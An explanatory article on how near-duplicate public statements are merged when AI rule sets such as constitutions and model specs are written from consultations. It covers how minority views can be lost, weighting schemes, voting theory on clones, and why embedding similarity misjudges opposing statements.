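# Merging similar value statements when AI rules are written from public input: how minority positions are lost or kept

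## How public statements become AI rules, and where views can drop out

Companies that build AI models write down how they want the models to behave, and several projects have asked members of the public what those rules should be. These consultations collect hundreds or thousands of short statements, many of them nearly alike, and someone has to reduce them to a list that a developer can use. Part of that work is merging, which replaces two or more near-duplicates with a single statement, either one of the originals or a new sentence. Statements count as near-duplicates when someone judges that they say the same thing in different words. One criticism of merging is that it erases minority positions. Testing that claim requires distinguishing merging from the several other points between the public and the model where a view can be lost, and specifying what "minority" means, since people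 use the word differently.

### Rule sets and how developers use them

A rule set is a written list of principles that a developer uses to train an AI model or judge its answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its rule set a constitution. The term comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which describes a method developed at the company for training a chatbot to avoid harmful answers. The researchers used short written principles instead of paying people to label harmful answers one by one.

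The method has two phases. In the first, a model answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply, criticises its answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrites it. It does this four times per prompt. The researchers then trained a model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, the newly trained model writes two answers to the same prompt, and another model, the feedback model, picks the better one according to a principle drawn at random from a set of sixteen. Under one principle, the better answer is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers collected 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed them with human judgements of helpfulness, and trained a scoring model on the mixture. They then trained the chatbot further, using the scores as its reward.

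Because principles are drawn at random, both their wording and how often an idea is repeated matter when statements are merged. If every principle has the same chance of being drawn, each is used in roughly 11,400 of the comparisons, so losing a few words from one can affect a lot of training data. An idea that appears in three of the sixteen principles also comes up three times as often as an idea that appears in one. Bai and colleagues admitted that many of their principles were "quite similar" and that they had picked them ad hoc, and they thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo the list. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this with about a thousand US adults and trained a model on the public's list by the same method.

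In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains what it asks for, on the theory that a model that understands why a rule exists will apply it better in unforeseen situations. A few absolute prohibitions remain. Mor, Abend and colleagues put the document's length at 84 pages in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. The company wrote it primarily for Claude to read, according to Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, and Claude models use it to produce training material, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers.

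OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a hierarchy of hard rules that users and outside developers cannot override, a larger set of defaults that they can, and worked examples for difficult cases. The Model Spec is written mainly for people to read, and OpenAI uses several training methods to teach models its contents. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and notes that much of the detailed style guidance was removed. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and judged them philosophically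 and practically similar. Other developers around the world have also begun to publish such documents, and *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write them.

Random drawing of principles from a list accurately describes Anthropic's method in 2022 and the public experiment that Huang and colleagues built on it. It poorly describes the two companies' published practice in 2026. Anthropic still ranks answers against a written text, but its announcement mentions no random draw. This difference affects public input because a flat list can only include or omit a participant's view, while a document like the Model Spec can also include it at a low rank, as a default that any user may switch off. Where developers write reasons into the text, they can also include the reasons that participants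 give.

### Polis, the usual tool for collecting statements

Huang and colleagues gathered their statements with a modified version of Polis, an open-source web application that governments, journalists and civic groups have used for consultations. The organisers pose a question, and participants answer with short statements. Other participants see these one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. Participants can't reply to a statement, so someone who dislikes its wording can only vote against it or write another one, which is one source of near-duplicates.

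Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the software processes votes. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, entering +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each blank with the average vote on that statement. It then reduces the table to a flat map on which people who voted alike sit close together. The filled-in averages pull infrequent voters towards the middle, so the software corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number on which that person voted. For someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements, the distance doubles. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into two to five opinion groups, using whichever number separates people most cleanly.

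These settings limit which minorities Polis can find. Small and colleagues drop anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. With a flat map and at most five groups, a few dozen people who differ from everyone else on one issue may never appear as a group.

The software also takes no account of what the statements mean. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association who gave up on Polis after one trial because the statements it presented as consensus had "no substantive connections" with each other. Polis also keeps near-duplicate statements in separate columns, each with its own votes from partly different people. Since even statements with identical votes may be about different things, the votes can't determine which statements to merge. A person or another piece of software has to judge that.

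### The stages between a statement and a trained model

A statement typically passes through collection, moderation, grouping, merging, selection, rewording and training. It can disappear, or change, at any of them.

Some views and details are lost when statements are collected, before any are merged. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation with about a thousand people living in 19 countries, but it included only people who could read English. Polis, as Connor points out, limits a statement to 140 characters, which leaves little room for an exception or a reason.

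Moderators then remove statements they consider abusive, off-topic or unintelligible. Huang and colleagues also removed duplicates at this stage, and their moderation as a whole cut 1,127 submitted statements to 275. Removing a duplicate is effectively a merge, since only one version is kept. It also tends to attract less attention than a rewrite, because it creates no new sentence for anyone to object to.

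Grouping sorts the remaining statements by subject or similarity, either by hand or with software that scores how alike two texts are. These are groups of statements, unlike the opinion groups on a Polis map, which are groups of people. Merging then turns each set of near-duplicates into one statement. Selection determines which statements go forward, usually by votes. Huang and colleagues ranked theirs by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree.

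Rewording turns a statement into a principle, which is an instruction in the form the rule set requires. "The AI should admit when it does not know" might become "Choose the response that is most open about uncertainty", which slightly changes the meaning from not knowing to being unsure. The last step is training, and a principle that remains through every earlier step can still have little effect. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

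Projects order the stages differently. Huang and colleagues selected statements first and merged them afterwards, so their participants had voted on the original sentences but not on the merged ones. An organiser who merges before the vote gets votes on the actual rule but doesn't learn how the originals would have fared.

In OpenAI's consultation, people ranked four possible answers to a prompt and explained their choices, and OpenAI derived rules from these responses later. In one version of the procedure, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement between the participants and the Model Spec and proposed changes. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and noticed a point about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated version missed. Both versions concentrated on preferences that participants shared. Internal reviewers then decided which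 proposals to adopt, and OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. The procedure involved a great deal of merging, all of it in turning many rankings into one rule. It never compared one participant's proposed rule with another's, so there are no pairs of statements to examine afterwards.

### Reasons for merging

Organisers have practical reasons to merge similar statements, most obviously to keep the list short. Bai and colleagues preferred a short list of principles to tens of thousands of human labels partly because nobody can read that many labels and work out what they add up to. A list with forty versions of "be honest" would lose much of that advantage. They also found that the harmlessness scores of rewritten answers hardly changed when they varied the number of principles, though they expected a longer list to produce more varied answers. The experiment did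 not test whether a short list represents the people whose views went into it.

Repetition also uses up votes that could have gone to other ideas. The 1,002 participants in Huang and colleagues' consultation cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 38 each, so most of them never saw most of the 275 statements left after moderation. To limit duplicates, the organisers required people to vote on thirty statements before adding their own.

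The remaining reason to merge similar statements is to keep an idea from counting for more merely because several people typed it, some of them without having seen the earlier versions. Huang and colleagues merged statements for this reason. When principles are drawn at random, three copies of an idea get three times as many draws as one. The effect is harder to specify for an 84-page document that a model learns from as a whole. Repetition may still add emphasis there, but counting sentences doesn't show how much.

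### Three meanings of "minority position"

A minority position is a view that few participants hold. The three ways to identify one do not pick out the same views.

If minorities are defined by votes, which is one way to do it, a position is in the minority when few voters agree with it or when its supporters make up one of the smaller opinion groups. Polis can find only this kind of minority, and only among statements that somebody submitted and enough people voted on.

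Minorities can also be identified by what people report about themselves, such as their religion, disability, first language or ethnic background. Organisers have to ask for this information, and they cannot always do so. Huang and colleagues recruited participants through a survey company's tools, which did not allow them to include race. Without data on race, nobody can tell whether a racial minority's views survived the merging, however carefully it was done.

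The last is rarity of content, where only one or two people submitted the idea. A rare idea may be very popular. Suppose a single participant, who is blind, writes that the AI should describe any picture it produces, and 95 per cent of voters agree. The statement comes from a minority by self-description, but it is a majority view by votes. It would pass a vote threshold, but a careless merge into "The AI should be helpful to everyone" would lose the request for descriptions. The opposite can also happen. If three hundred people out of a thousand submit versions of a view that the other seven hundred reject, merging the versions keeps the view intact, but the threshold removes it.

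### Four kinds of loss

The word "erased" covers several different things that can happen to a view. The examples below are invented.

Merging similar statements can delete a view entirely. For example, one participant might write "The AI should never imitate a dead relative" and another "The AI should never pretend to be human". If an organiser groups the two statements and keeps only the second, a chatbot could say it is a machine and then speak in the voice of someone's late mother without breaking the remaining rule. Moderation and vote thresholds also delete views, but more openly.

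Merging similar statements may remove a qualification. For example, "The AI should keep what I tell it private, unless a child is in danger" might be merged with a dozen simpler statements about privacy into the rule "Choose the response that best protects the user's privacy". The rule keeps the participant's main point but drops the exception, so the AI is instructed to protect privacy even when a child is in danger, which that participant considered wrong.

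A rule may keep a request but lose the reason for it. Suppose two people ask for simple answers, one because she is reading in her second language and the other because he is in a hurry, and both requests become "Choose the simplest response". She would have welcomed a longer answer that explained the difficult words, but he would not. The rule gives a model no way to tell the two situations apart, and a list of one-line principles may never have had room for the difference.

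Finally, an editor may reword a disagreement as an agreement. For example, "The AI should refuse to discuss religion" and "The AI should talk about religion as freely as about anything else" could be merged into "Choose the response that treats religion with respect". Neither participant would object to this rule, but it leaves open whether the AI should discuss religion at all, which was their only disagreement. An organiser who counts the statements behind the rule will find both, and the rule would probably score very well in a vote.

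## Whether to merge at all: what it does to the weight of each view

Suppose twenty participants in a consultation each submit one statement. Twelve ask the AI, in various words, to stay neutral on contested questions. Two ask it to take a side when the evidence is clear. The other six each write about a different, unrelated subject. The developer then trains a model by the 2022 method, which uses one randomly drawn principle for each comparison between two answers. The weight of a view is its share of the draws.

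If the organiser merges nothing, "stay neutral" has 60 per cent of the weight (12/20), "take a side when the evidence is clear" has 10 per cent (2/20), and each unrelated statement has 5 per cent. Merging the statements within each view leaves eight rules with 12.5 per cent each. In a training run with 182,831 comparisons, the number Bai and colleagues collected, merging would raise the number decided by the minority view from about 18,300 to about 22,900 and reduce the number decided by the majority view from about 109,700 to about 22,900. The minority view gains little in absolute terms, but the majority view no longer outweighs it six to one. The six unrelated statements gain the most, going from 30 per cent of the weight to 75 per cent.

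The organiser could instead merge all fourteen statements about neutrality into one rule, "be balanced and follow the evidence". That leaves seven rules with 14.3 per cent each, and neither the majority nor the minority has a rule of its own. But a model that reads "be balanced" as a request for neutrality will still do most of what the twelve in the majority wanted, and nothing in the new rule tells it to take a side.

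The weights also shift if the organiser merges one side more thoroughly than the other. If the organiser merges the twelve majority statements but overlooks the two minority ones, nine rules remain, of which the minority has two (22 per cent) and the majority one (11 per cent). Merging only the minority's pair leaves nineteen rules and cuts the minority's share to 5 per cent.

A principle affects training only when it favours one of the two answers, so the six unrelated rules can be ignored for a prompt where the evidence is clear and the choice is between a neutral answer and one that takes a side. Before merging, the neutral answer wins 12 of every 14 comparisons, or 86 per cent. Scoring models usually calculate the chance that one answer beats another as e^a/(e^a + e^b), where a and b are the answers' scores, so this win rate gives the neutral answer a lead of ln 6, or about 1.8. After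 merging within each view, two participants carry as much weight as the other twelve, so each answer wins half the time and the gap is zero.

### Clones in voting theory

In social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, near-identical options are called clones. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman defined two candidates as clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether a non-clone wins, and if a clone would have won, a remaining clone still does.

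*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a group choosing where to eat. Fifty-two per cent prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48 per cent an Indian one. Then the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, and its supporters split evenly between them. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, the Indian restaurant now beats the two floors by 48 per cent to 26 each. Instant-runoff voting avoids this by eliminating the option with the fewest first places, which is one of the floors. That floor's supporters move to the other floor, which wins 52 to 48.

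They applied the idea to AI because developers often train chatbots on people's choices between answers, and two answers to the same prompt can be very alike. Some standard training methods also implicitly rank answers by Borda count, in which an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Borda count lacks independence of clones. Drawing principles at random lacks it too, but there every extra copy of "stay neutral" helps the people who want neutrality, whereas splitting the Chinese restaurant in two hurt its supporters.

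Exact clones are uncommon when there are many voters, and the guarantee weakens quickly without them. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, proved that with four or more candidates, removing one of a pair of near-clones can change the result under instant-runoff voting and two other well-known clone-proof rules, even if only a tiny fraction of voters rank the pair apart. The rules do better in practice. Delemazure examined 2,581 votes from an experiment in which five people at a time ranked four statements that an AI had written from their opinions. In 36.5 per cent of the votes, at least two statements were exact clones, about twice the rate expected from random rankings. Where four of the five people ranked a pair side by side, removing either statement left the instant-runoff result unchanged for 85 per cent of pairs, and the plurality result unchanged for 73 per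 cent.

Clones in this sense are defined only by how people rank the options, not by what the options mean, so they aren't necessarily near-duplicates. Delemazure also looked at 48 figure-skating competitions and found perfect clones in 22 of them, meaning different skaters whom every judge had ranked next to each other. Statements with identical votes can likewise differ in meaning.

### Weighting answers by how distinctive they are

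In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training AI on human choices, people compare pairs of answers and software fits a scoring model to their choices. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) wanted the scores to stay almost the same when somebody adds an answer almost identical to an existing one, and they proved that the standard fitting method does not guarantee this.

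Their counterexample has three answers, A, B and C, and three types of people, who make up 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the population. The standard method ranks answers by average win rate. A beats B 64 per cent of the time and C 45 per cent, while B beats C 64 per cent. Counting each answer's comparison with itself as a half, A totals 1.59, B 1.50 and C 1.41, so A comes first. Adding an exact copy of C gives A another 0.45 and B another 0.64, which puts B ahead by 2.14 to 2.04. The winner changes even though nobody's preferences have, because B beats C more often than A does and C is now counted twice.

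Procaccia and colleagues propose giving each answer a weight according to how distinctive it is. The procedure has three steps:

1. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers made so that texts used in similar ways get similar numbers. The list serves as the answer's position in a space of possible answers.
2. Each answer receives a weight equal to the share of that space lying closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Answers in a crowded area divide the surrounding space between them, and an isolated answer keeps a large region to itself.
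3. When fitting the scores, the software multiplies the importance of each comparison by the weights of the two answers in it.

They illustrate the weights with answers at three corners of a square with sides of length 1. The answers at (0,0) and (1,1) each have a weight of 0.375, and the one at (1,0) has 0.25. Adding a near-copy of (1,1) at (0.9,1) lowers the weights of (0,0) and (1,0) only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The original at (1,1) drops to 0.025, and the near-copy gets 0.395. Together the pair has 0.42, close to the 0.375 that the original had alone.

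Procaccia and colleagues proved that this weighting makes the scores robust to near-copies, provided that people value similar answers similarly and the data contain enough comparisons of every pair. They also tested it on the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and also played three types of judge with different tastes. For a second dataset, the researchers added descriptions of restaurants, which are close to those about food. The standard method scored romance highest on the first dataset and art highest on the second, while the weighted scores hardly changed. The researchers designed the test to bring out the problem and say it doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in real data.

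Merging identical answers by combining their data before training also removes the distortion. Procaccia and colleagues point out that this won't work for near-copies in general. Pairs just below any similarity threshold still count twice, while pairs just above it count once, so a small change in wording can double an idea's weight.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, also criticise the uneven split between the original and its near-copy, because close neighbours can receive entirely different weights and tiny changes in position can cause large jumps in weight. This matters little for Procaccia and colleagues' purpose, since two almost identical answers end up with almost identical scores whichever holds the weight. It would matter more if a developer used the method to weight principles. Someone could then submit "mention the evidence when it is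 clear", a milder version of "take a side when the evidence is clear", and draw most of the weight away from the original.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer suggest a different calculation, which starts with a circle of fixed radius around every item. Each point inside at least one circle counts as one vote, split equally among all the items whose circles contain it, and an item's weight is its share of the total. Items that are close together have almost the same circle, so they get almost the same weight. They also mention a simpler version, which sorts the items into clusters, gives every cluster the same weight, and divides that weight equally among the items in the cluster. Applied to the twenty statements, the simpler version gives each view 12.5 per cent, as merging does, but keeps all twenty wordings. Each "stay neutral" statement has about 1 per cent and each "take a side" statement 6.25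 per cent.

### The case for counting heads

The work on clones concerns duplicate options, but a repeated principle is arguably more like a second voter, because the random-draw method uses a principle to choose one answer over another. Conitzer and colleagues discuss treating the principles of a rule set as voters and the AI's answers as candidates. In voting theory, a second copy of a candidate should change nothing, but a second voter with the same opinion should count in full. Voting rules are usually required to be anonymous, meaning that swapping two people's ballots never changes the result, which rules out giving some people's votes extra weight.

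Independence of clones therefore can't settle whether to merge the twelve "stay neutral" statements. If they are twelve copies of one proposal, merging them removes accidental duplicates. But if they are the opinions of twelve people, merging gives each of the two minority participants six times as much weight as each of the twelve, and each person who wrote an unrelated statement twelve times as much. Berriaud and Wattenhofer, whose main concern is how to combine many test tasks into one score for an AI model, draw a similar distinction between tasks and voters. Similar tasks may share a vote because tasks don't have to be treated equally, whereas treating voters equally matters a great deal.

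Repetition can be evidence of how widely a view is shared. Twelve of twenty participants independently thought of neutrality when asked what an AI should do, and a developer who gives every idea the same weight discards that information. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements so that repeated ideas would not count for more, but an idea that more people raised arguably should count for more.

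One answer is that participants may not have been independent. Conitzer and colleagues note that some people's input may depend on other people's, and that a developer might then reasonably depart from anonymity. They also describe false-name-proofness, the requirement that nobody can benefit from taking part under several accounts, which is relevant to any vote held over the internet. A count of statements doesn't meet this requirement. If one person wrote five of the twelve "stay neutral" statements, only eight people hold that view, and counting people instead of statements lowers its share from 60 per cent to 50 (8 of 16). The minority's share rises to 12.5 per cent without any change to the rules.

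The number of statements is also a poor measure of support when participants can vote, because people who see their view on the list can agree with it instead of typing it again. Huang and colleagues required thirty votes before anyone could add a statement, which probably suppressed repeats of the most popular ideas in particular. An idea that appears twice may have hundreds of supporters, so organisers who want a head count should count votes. But they can't simply add up the votes for near-duplicates. If 300 people agree with one version and 280 with another, the number of supporters could be anywhere from 300 to 580, depending on how many agreed with both. Since Polis participants see only some of the statements, organisers often won't know the overlap.

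A head count also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Procaccia and colleagues proved that choices between pairs can't reliably reveal a population's average strength of preference. Their proof compares two populations. In one, everyone mildly prefers B to A. In the other, half strongly prefer B and half slightly prefer A. Both populations choose A a third of the time, and no method of analysing those choices can tell them apart. Similarly, a count of two participants for evidence and twelve for neutrality would be the same whether the two care intensely and the twelve mildly, or the reverse.

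### Merging the text and keeping the count

An organiser can decide separately how many wordings to keep and how much weight to give each view. After merging the twelve statements into one rule, the developer can still draw that rule 60 per cent of the time and the minority's rule 10 per cent of the time, instead of giving all eight rules an equal chance. This preserves the original weights with a shorter list. One compromise is to weight each rule by the square root of the number of statements behind it. The table compares these choices for the twenty statements.

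| Choice | Rules | "Stay neutral" | "Take a side when the evidence is clear" | Each unrelated statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 20 | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| Merge within each view, equal weight per rule | 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Merge within each view, weight by count | 8 | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| Merge within each view, weight by square root of count | 8 | 32% | 13% | 9% |
| Keep every wording, equal weight per view | 20 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
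| Merge the two views into one rule, equal weight per rule | 7 | No rule of its own | No rule of its own | 14.3% |
| Merge the two views into one rule, weight by count | 7 | No rule of its own | No rule of its own | 5% |

Giving each rule equal weight favours people in small groups and people whose ideas nobody else raised. It also favours anyone who can persuade the organiser that two similar statements are different, since a view split into two rules gets twice the weight. Weighting by count favours large groups, including those that organise campaigns to submit the same statement many times. In this example, the square-root compromise suits the minority slightly better than equal weights do, because it takes some weight from the unrelated statements.

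Keeping the count helps only if the merged rule matches what its supporters meant. In the last row of the table, "be balanced and follow the evidence" receives 70 per cent of the draws because fourteen people are counted as supporting it. Two of them wanted the AI to take sides, and their statements now add weight to a rule that doesn't include that. They would have been better off if the organiser had deleted their statements, because the statements would then not have counted towards the rule's total.

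The choice of weights matters most when two rules conflict. "Stay neutral" and "take a side when the evidence is clear" give opposite instructions for the same prompt, so more weight for one means less influence for the other. There is a good case for considering the number of supporters here. A rule about describing pictures to blind users doesn't conflict with either. Ranking it low because only one person thought of it would make the AI worse for blind users and hardly any better for people who want neutrality. It might be sensible to include a rule for every distinct subject and use the number of supporters to decide between conflicting rules on the same subject. Later stages can also use these numbers, for instance by selecting rules in proportion to their support.

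A long document like Anthropic's has no draw to adjust, but it can still make the majority's view the default and the minority's view a stated exception, or give more space to one than the other. A count of supporters would help its writers decide, if someone has kept one.

### An experiment with removing duplicates

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens to a rule set when nobody removes the duplicates. In its method, a language model suggests principles that could explain each choice people made between answers. Software then groups similar suggestions by their embeddings and keeps one from each group at random. The language model tests how well each remaining principle predicts the choices, and the best few become the rule set. The researchers then gave the whole rule set to an AI judge and counted how often its choices matched people's.

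They ran the procedure with and without removing duplicates on four datasets, six times each. Three were small artificial sets. The "orthogonal" set used preferences on which the model should have no strong opinion, such as cats over dogs. The "aligned" set used preferences that models already have, such as truthful over false answers, and the "unaligned" set reversed these. The fourth dataset reversed real human choices from a collection called AlpacaEval.

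| Dataset | Agreement with duplicates removed | Agreement with duplicates kept |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, orthogonal | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Artificial, aligned | 92.2% | 93.9% |
| Artificial, unaligned | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 66.4% | 70.0% |

The results are mixed, and every difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the original procedure (6.9 to 9.8 percentage points), so they could all be due to chance. Findeis and colleagues nevertheless offer a plausible explanation for the pattern. The orthogonal set has three unrelated preferences, and duplicates can fill up a short list before all three are on it. In the reversed AlpacaEval data, the judge has to make the opposite of its usual choices, and repeating an instruction may help it do so. They still recommend removing duplicates in most cases, mainly because a shorter list takes fewer resources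 to test and is easier to read, but suggest that repeating selected principles may be worth studying.

If the explanation is right, giving views equal weight in the rules doesn't guarantee them equal influence on the model. A model whose earlier training has made it cautious would follow "stay neutral" after reading it once but might need to read "take a side" several times before following it. Merging the minority's two statements would then reduce the minority's influence more than the number of statements alone would imply. The evidence for this is thin, and it comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old models. The experiment also measured agreement with a whole dataset, so losing a principle that only a few choices depended on would barely have changed the score.

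Two other steps in the procedure put rare views at greater risk than removing duplicates does. By default, Findeis and colleagues discard any principle relevant to less than 10 per cent of the choices, however well it predicts those few. The software also keeps one member of each group at random, so a rare view can be lost if it is grouped with a more common one. If all fourteen statements about neutrality were put into one group, there would be a six in seven chance of keeping a version of "stay neutral" and dropping the minority's view, without anyone having compared the two.

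## Who decides that two statements say the same thing

Real statements are often harder to sort than the twenty in the earlier example, where twelve participants clearly wanted neutrality and two didn't. "The AI should present both sides" and "The AI should keep its opinions to itself" could be one rule or two, and the weights in the rule set depend on which. An organiser can leave that judgement to project staff, an embedding with a similarity threshold, a language model with written criteria, or the people who wrote the statements.

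Under a strict test, two statements in a rule set say the same thing only if a model following one would always choose the same answer as a model following the other. The two statements above fail this test. If asked whether vaccines cause autism, an AI could keep its opinions to itself by reporting what studies have found, but to present both sides it would also have to make the case for a link. Applying the test takes imagination, because someone has to think of a prompt where the two rules lead to different answers.

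Comparing every pair of statements also takes a long time. A set of n statements contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the 1,127 statements that Huang and colleagues started with make 634,501 pairs, and the 275 left after moderation make 37,675. At ten seconds a pair, one person would need about 1,760 hours for the full set and 105 for the moderated one. Staff therefore tend to sort statements into piles and compare only within each pile, or let software propose matches.

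### Embeddings, similarity scores and clusters

Software usually groups statements in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each statement into an embedding, typically a list of several hundred numbers.
2. For every pair, the software calculates a cosine similarity. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the sizes of both lists. A list's size is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.
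3. The organiser, or whoever wrote the software, sets a similarity threshold. Pairs that score above it count as the same.
4. A clustering algorithm turns the matching pairs into groups.

As a simple example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have a size of 5, so their similarity is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the similarity is 0. The highest possible score is 1, for lists that point in exactly the same direction.

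The fourth step matters because similarity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. Suppose three participants write these statements:

- A: "The AI should never give medical advice."
- B: "The AI should be careful with medical questions and send people to a doctor."
- C: "The AI should answer medical questions and say when to see a doctor."

Under single linkage, a statement joins a group if it is similar enough to any one member. With a threshold of 0.80, statements A and B are grouped because they score 0.86, and C joins because it scores 0.85 with B. A and C end up in the same group even though they score only 0.70 with each other, and one is a ban on medical advice while the other is a request for it.

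Other linkage rules keep C out. Average linkage compares C with the whole group, and the average of 0.85 and 0.70 is 0.775. Complete linkage requires every pair in a group to pass, and A and C don't. But both still put B with A, because 0.86 is the highest score, and B's author then counts as a supporter of whatever rule is written from a group that includes a ban. If B had scored 0.85 with A and 0.86 with C, B would have been grouped with C.

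Someone always makes these choices, but organisers rarely see them. Mantis' *Embeddings and projection*, part of the manual for a tool that draws maps of text collections, lists seven linkage rules. It also warns that two points can be close together on the map but far apart in the embedding, because reducing hundreds of numbers to two loses information. An organiser who merges statements because their dots touch may be merging texts that even the software scores as different. An NVIDIA tool for removing duplicates from training data has settings for both the threshold and which duplicate to keep.

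Consultation tools mostly group statements by topic, and statements on the same topic don't always say the same thing. Polis 2.0, the newer version of the voting software, embeds statements and clusters them into topics, separately from the opinion groups it finds in the votes. Talk to the City, an open-source tool for analysing public comments, also began with embeddings and clusters, but later versions use a language model to draw up topics and sort people's claims into them. The Sensemaking tools from Google's Jigsaw unit also use a language model to propose topics and assign each statement to one or more of them. These groups help people find their way through a thousand statements. But if a later step writes one sentence for each group, it can merge opposing statements, since "refuse to discuss religion" and "talk about religion freely" belong under the same topic.

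### Why opposite statements get high scores

Embeddings are good at matching statements on the same subject but poor at distinguishing opposing positions on it. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, described this problem in sentence transformers, a widely used family of embedding models. They retrained one of these models to separate opposing views, using arguments for and against controversial claims.

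Part of the cause is that people can reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, while restating it in fresh words changes almost all of the wording. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) measured overlap as the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Typical reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful restatements about 0.06. One embedding model gave a similarity score of 0.96 to a pair of opposite instructions, one to withhold a study drug from people with chest tightness and the other to administer it to them.

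*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives another example, in which a sentence about fighting obesity scored 0.82 with a close paraphrase and 0.94 with its own negation. Any threshold low enough to merge the paraphrase would also merge the negation.

The largest of these experiments used text from real consultations. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) drew on eleven datasets, five of them from Polis, in which people had written opinions and rated statements by other people or an AI. GPT-4o rewrote 875 of the participants' own texts twice, once with the same opinion in different words and once with the opposite opinion in nearly the same words. An embedding passed if it scored the rewrite with the same opinion as closer to the original than the other rewrite.

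In one case, a participant had argued that something should be legal because "Religion has no place in politics if we truly want to be free". The version that reversed this opinion scored 0.87, and the version that kept it scored 0.82. The table shows how often four embedding models were right overall, where guessing would give 50 per cent. It also shows their results on ordinary data, where they had to tell which of two real statements a participant had rated higher, and on both tasks after Blair and colleagues retrained them on similar artificial rewrites.

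| Embedding model | Ordinary data | Ordinary data, retrained | Rewrites | Rewrites, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

Two of the models got more than nine in ten of the rewrites wrong before retraining. They still did better than chance on ordinary data, where people approved of the statements the models placed closest to their own about 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the most distant ones. Blair and colleagues say this is because people who share an opinion often use similar words. An organiser who spot-checks an embedding on typical statements may therefore find that it works reasonably well, even though it fails on opposing statements in similar words, where a wrong merge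 does the most damage.

Retraining helps, but the results may not apply to AI rules. Only one of the eleven datasets concerned chatbots. It came from a survey about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users, and retraining the best model lowered its accuracy on that dataset from 69.7 to 65.9 per cent. Ghafouri and colleagues' stance-aware model averaged 58.5 per cent across all eleven datasets, below the ordinary Sentence-T5-XL. On the chatbot survey it scored 36.4 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

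Votes on the same topic are more useful. When Blair and colleagues used participants' ratings to adjust an embedding separately for each consultation, it reached 77.6 per cent on ordinary data and 81.1 per cent on the rewrites. About fifty comparisons were enough to beat the general retraining. But people can vote alike on statements that differ in meaning, so votes are better at ruling out merges than at justifying them. If many participants agreed with one statement and disagreed with the other, the two didn't mean the same thing to them, whatever the embedding score.

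Frias found that changing "must" to "should", or changing a quantity, was even harder to detect than a negation. In the Model Spec, one such word can separate a hard rule from a default. Frias also tested a standard filter for removing redundant texts, with a threshold of 0.95, on nine embedding set-ups. The filter dropped the disagreeing text 20 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the set-up.

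Choosing a better threshold did not solve the problem. Frias tried five thresholds taken from real software, from 0.30 to 0.95, and averaged each one's success rates on pairs that agreed and pairs that didn't. The averages ranged from 45 to 70 per cent, where 50 is chance. The best threshold for closely worded pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56 from the best one for pairs in different words, and an organiser can't know in advance which kind of pair will come up. Frias worked alone with very small test sets of ten pairs per type, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the direction of the results matches what Blair and colleagues found with far more data.

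### How often people agree with each other

In one of the AI projects, three researchers merged the statements by hand. Project staff would rarely merge an instruction with its opposite, but even people who know the subject disagree about whether two statements say the same thing.

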